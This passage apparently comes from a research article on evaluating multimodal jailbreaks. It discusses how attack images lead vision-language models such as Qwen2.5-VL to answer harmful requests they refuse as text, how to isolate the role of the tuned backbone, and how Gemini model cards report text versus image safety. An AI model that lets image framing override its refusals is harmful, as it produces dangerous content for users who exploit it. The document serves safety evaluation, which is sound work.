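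Pairing also lets researchers read the answers that changed. Li and colleagues report that when a harmful picture made Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer requests it had refused as text, about half of its answers referred to the image first. They suggest that the image gives the model a different framing for the request.

Some answers change between runs only because of randomness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 54% and 53% of the same text questions in three runs. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* reduces this problem in its main comparisons by averaging three answers per request. Testers could average three answers per request in every condition.

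### The missing fourth cell

The design still lacks the untouched backbone's score on requests with an attack image, which can be called B₂. With it, a tester could calculate how much tuning changes the image's effect:

interaction = (V₂ − T) − (B₂ − B)

A positive value would mean that training had made image attacks more effective. Since the backbone can't process images, testers can only approximate B₂.

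One approximation is a model with a trained connector and a frozen backbone, such as LLaVA at the end of its first training stage. Its text-only score should equal B, so comparing the two checks the prompt template and settings. But such a model may read pictures badly or ignore instructions about them, and so score low without refusing. It also needs a test on harmless questions about the same kinds of picture.

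Another approach starts from the finished model and gradually restores the backbone's original weights while leaving the connector as it is:

restored weights = original + λ · (tuned − original)

At λ = 1 the model is the finished one, and at λ = 0 it has the original backbone's language weights. The tester measures T and V₂ at several values of λ. If the image effect shrinks as λ falls, and the model can still read the pictures, then the changes to the backbone probably contributed to the effect. However, the connector was trained to work with the tuned weights, so the model may lose its ability to read pictures well before λ reaches zero.

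Testers could also restore only some layers. Layers 6 to 14 are an obvious place to start because of Lee and colleagues' result, although they froze those layers during training rather than restoring them afterwards.

Neither method separates the loss of text refusals from everything else that visual tuning changes. A researcher could help address this by freezing the text-tuned and original backbones and training a connector for each on the same data. Neither backbone's weights would have been trained on images, so if the text-tuned version had weaker text refusals and was also easier to attack with images, that would be good evidence that erosion itself makes image attacks easier.

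The researcher would also have to optimise new adversarial images for each version.

The interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the earlier example, an image that multiplies the odds by four would add 12.4 points to the backbone's 5% score and 28.3 points to the score after tuning. The interaction would be about 16 points, even though the image multiplied the odds equally in both cases. Only an interaction that also appears in log-odds is good evidence that training changed the model's response to images.

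### Models with no backbone to compare

A model with open weights may still have no text-only backbone to test as a baseline. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Tung and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open-weight models that are natively multimodal. If such a model learned from images and text from the start, there is no earlier text-only version to run.

"Erosion" may not be a meaningful term for a natively multimodal model, because developers normally teach refusals late in training, when the model can already read images. A high rate of harmful answers to text could mean that the model never learned to refuse those requests or that later training weakened its refusals, and T alone can't distinguish these explanations.

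A developer could save versions of the model during training and test each with and without images to find the stages at which refusals weakened. Training a text-only version of the model on the same text would come closer to a real baseline, but would be very expensive for a large model.

A natively multimodal model has no separate backbone, but all the differences that don't involve one can still be measured. These tests are no less useful for such a model, because its image effect can still be large.

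Testers can run the same comparisons on closed models through their public interfaces, as Azulay and colleagues did with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these models may have a text-only backbone that the developer hasn't released. Others may not have one at all; Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, describes native support for text, vision and audio. In either case, outsiders can use T as an upper limit on any erosion but can't measure the erosion itself.

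The image effect is also harder to explain in a closed model, because an outsider can't separately vary the things that change when an image is attached. As Zhang and colleagues point out, attaching an image changes the provider's preprocessing, the request format, whether the image encoder runs, and how many visual tokens reach the model.

### What developers report

Google lists text and image safety separately. The table gives the changes reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). A negative number is an improvement.

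| Model | Card date | Compared with | Text requests | Requests with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 points | −0.33 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 points | −21.7 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 points | no change |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.4 points | 0.0 points |

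The Flash-Lite figures are a good reason to keep the two scores separate. Safety with images improved by almost 22 points while safety with text barely changed, and a combined score would have hidden the difference.

However, these figures are changes from an earlier model rather than rates, so an unchanged image score could mean that both models almost never give harmful answers or that both often do. If the text and image tests used the same requests, Flash-Lite's image effect would have fallen by about 20.5 points. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card, which uses the same format, doesn't specify whether the two tests share requests. The changes also can't be added up across cards, because Google DeepMind revises its tests and warns that results in different cards aren't directly comparable.

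Changes of a point or less may also be too small to interpret. Google manually reviewed the losses its automated tests found for Gemini 3.8 Flash and concluded that they were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. The card reports that unjustified refusals rose by 1.1 points, but it doesn't separate requests with images from those without. The figure might therefore not reveal whether a model had become safer with images simply by refusing more requests that include them.

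As of 23 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index had an entry for Gemini 4 Argon but none for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon or Neon.

Developers should also specify the system prompt used for each score. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, it found that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harm. If the text test included such instructions and the image test did not, comparing their scores would give a misleading estimate of the image's effect.

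The most useful addition to Google's cards would be the actual rates for text, blank images and attack images on the same set of requests, and the number of answers that changed. For a model built from a text-only backbone, the developer could also publish the backbone's score on those requests without releasing its weights.
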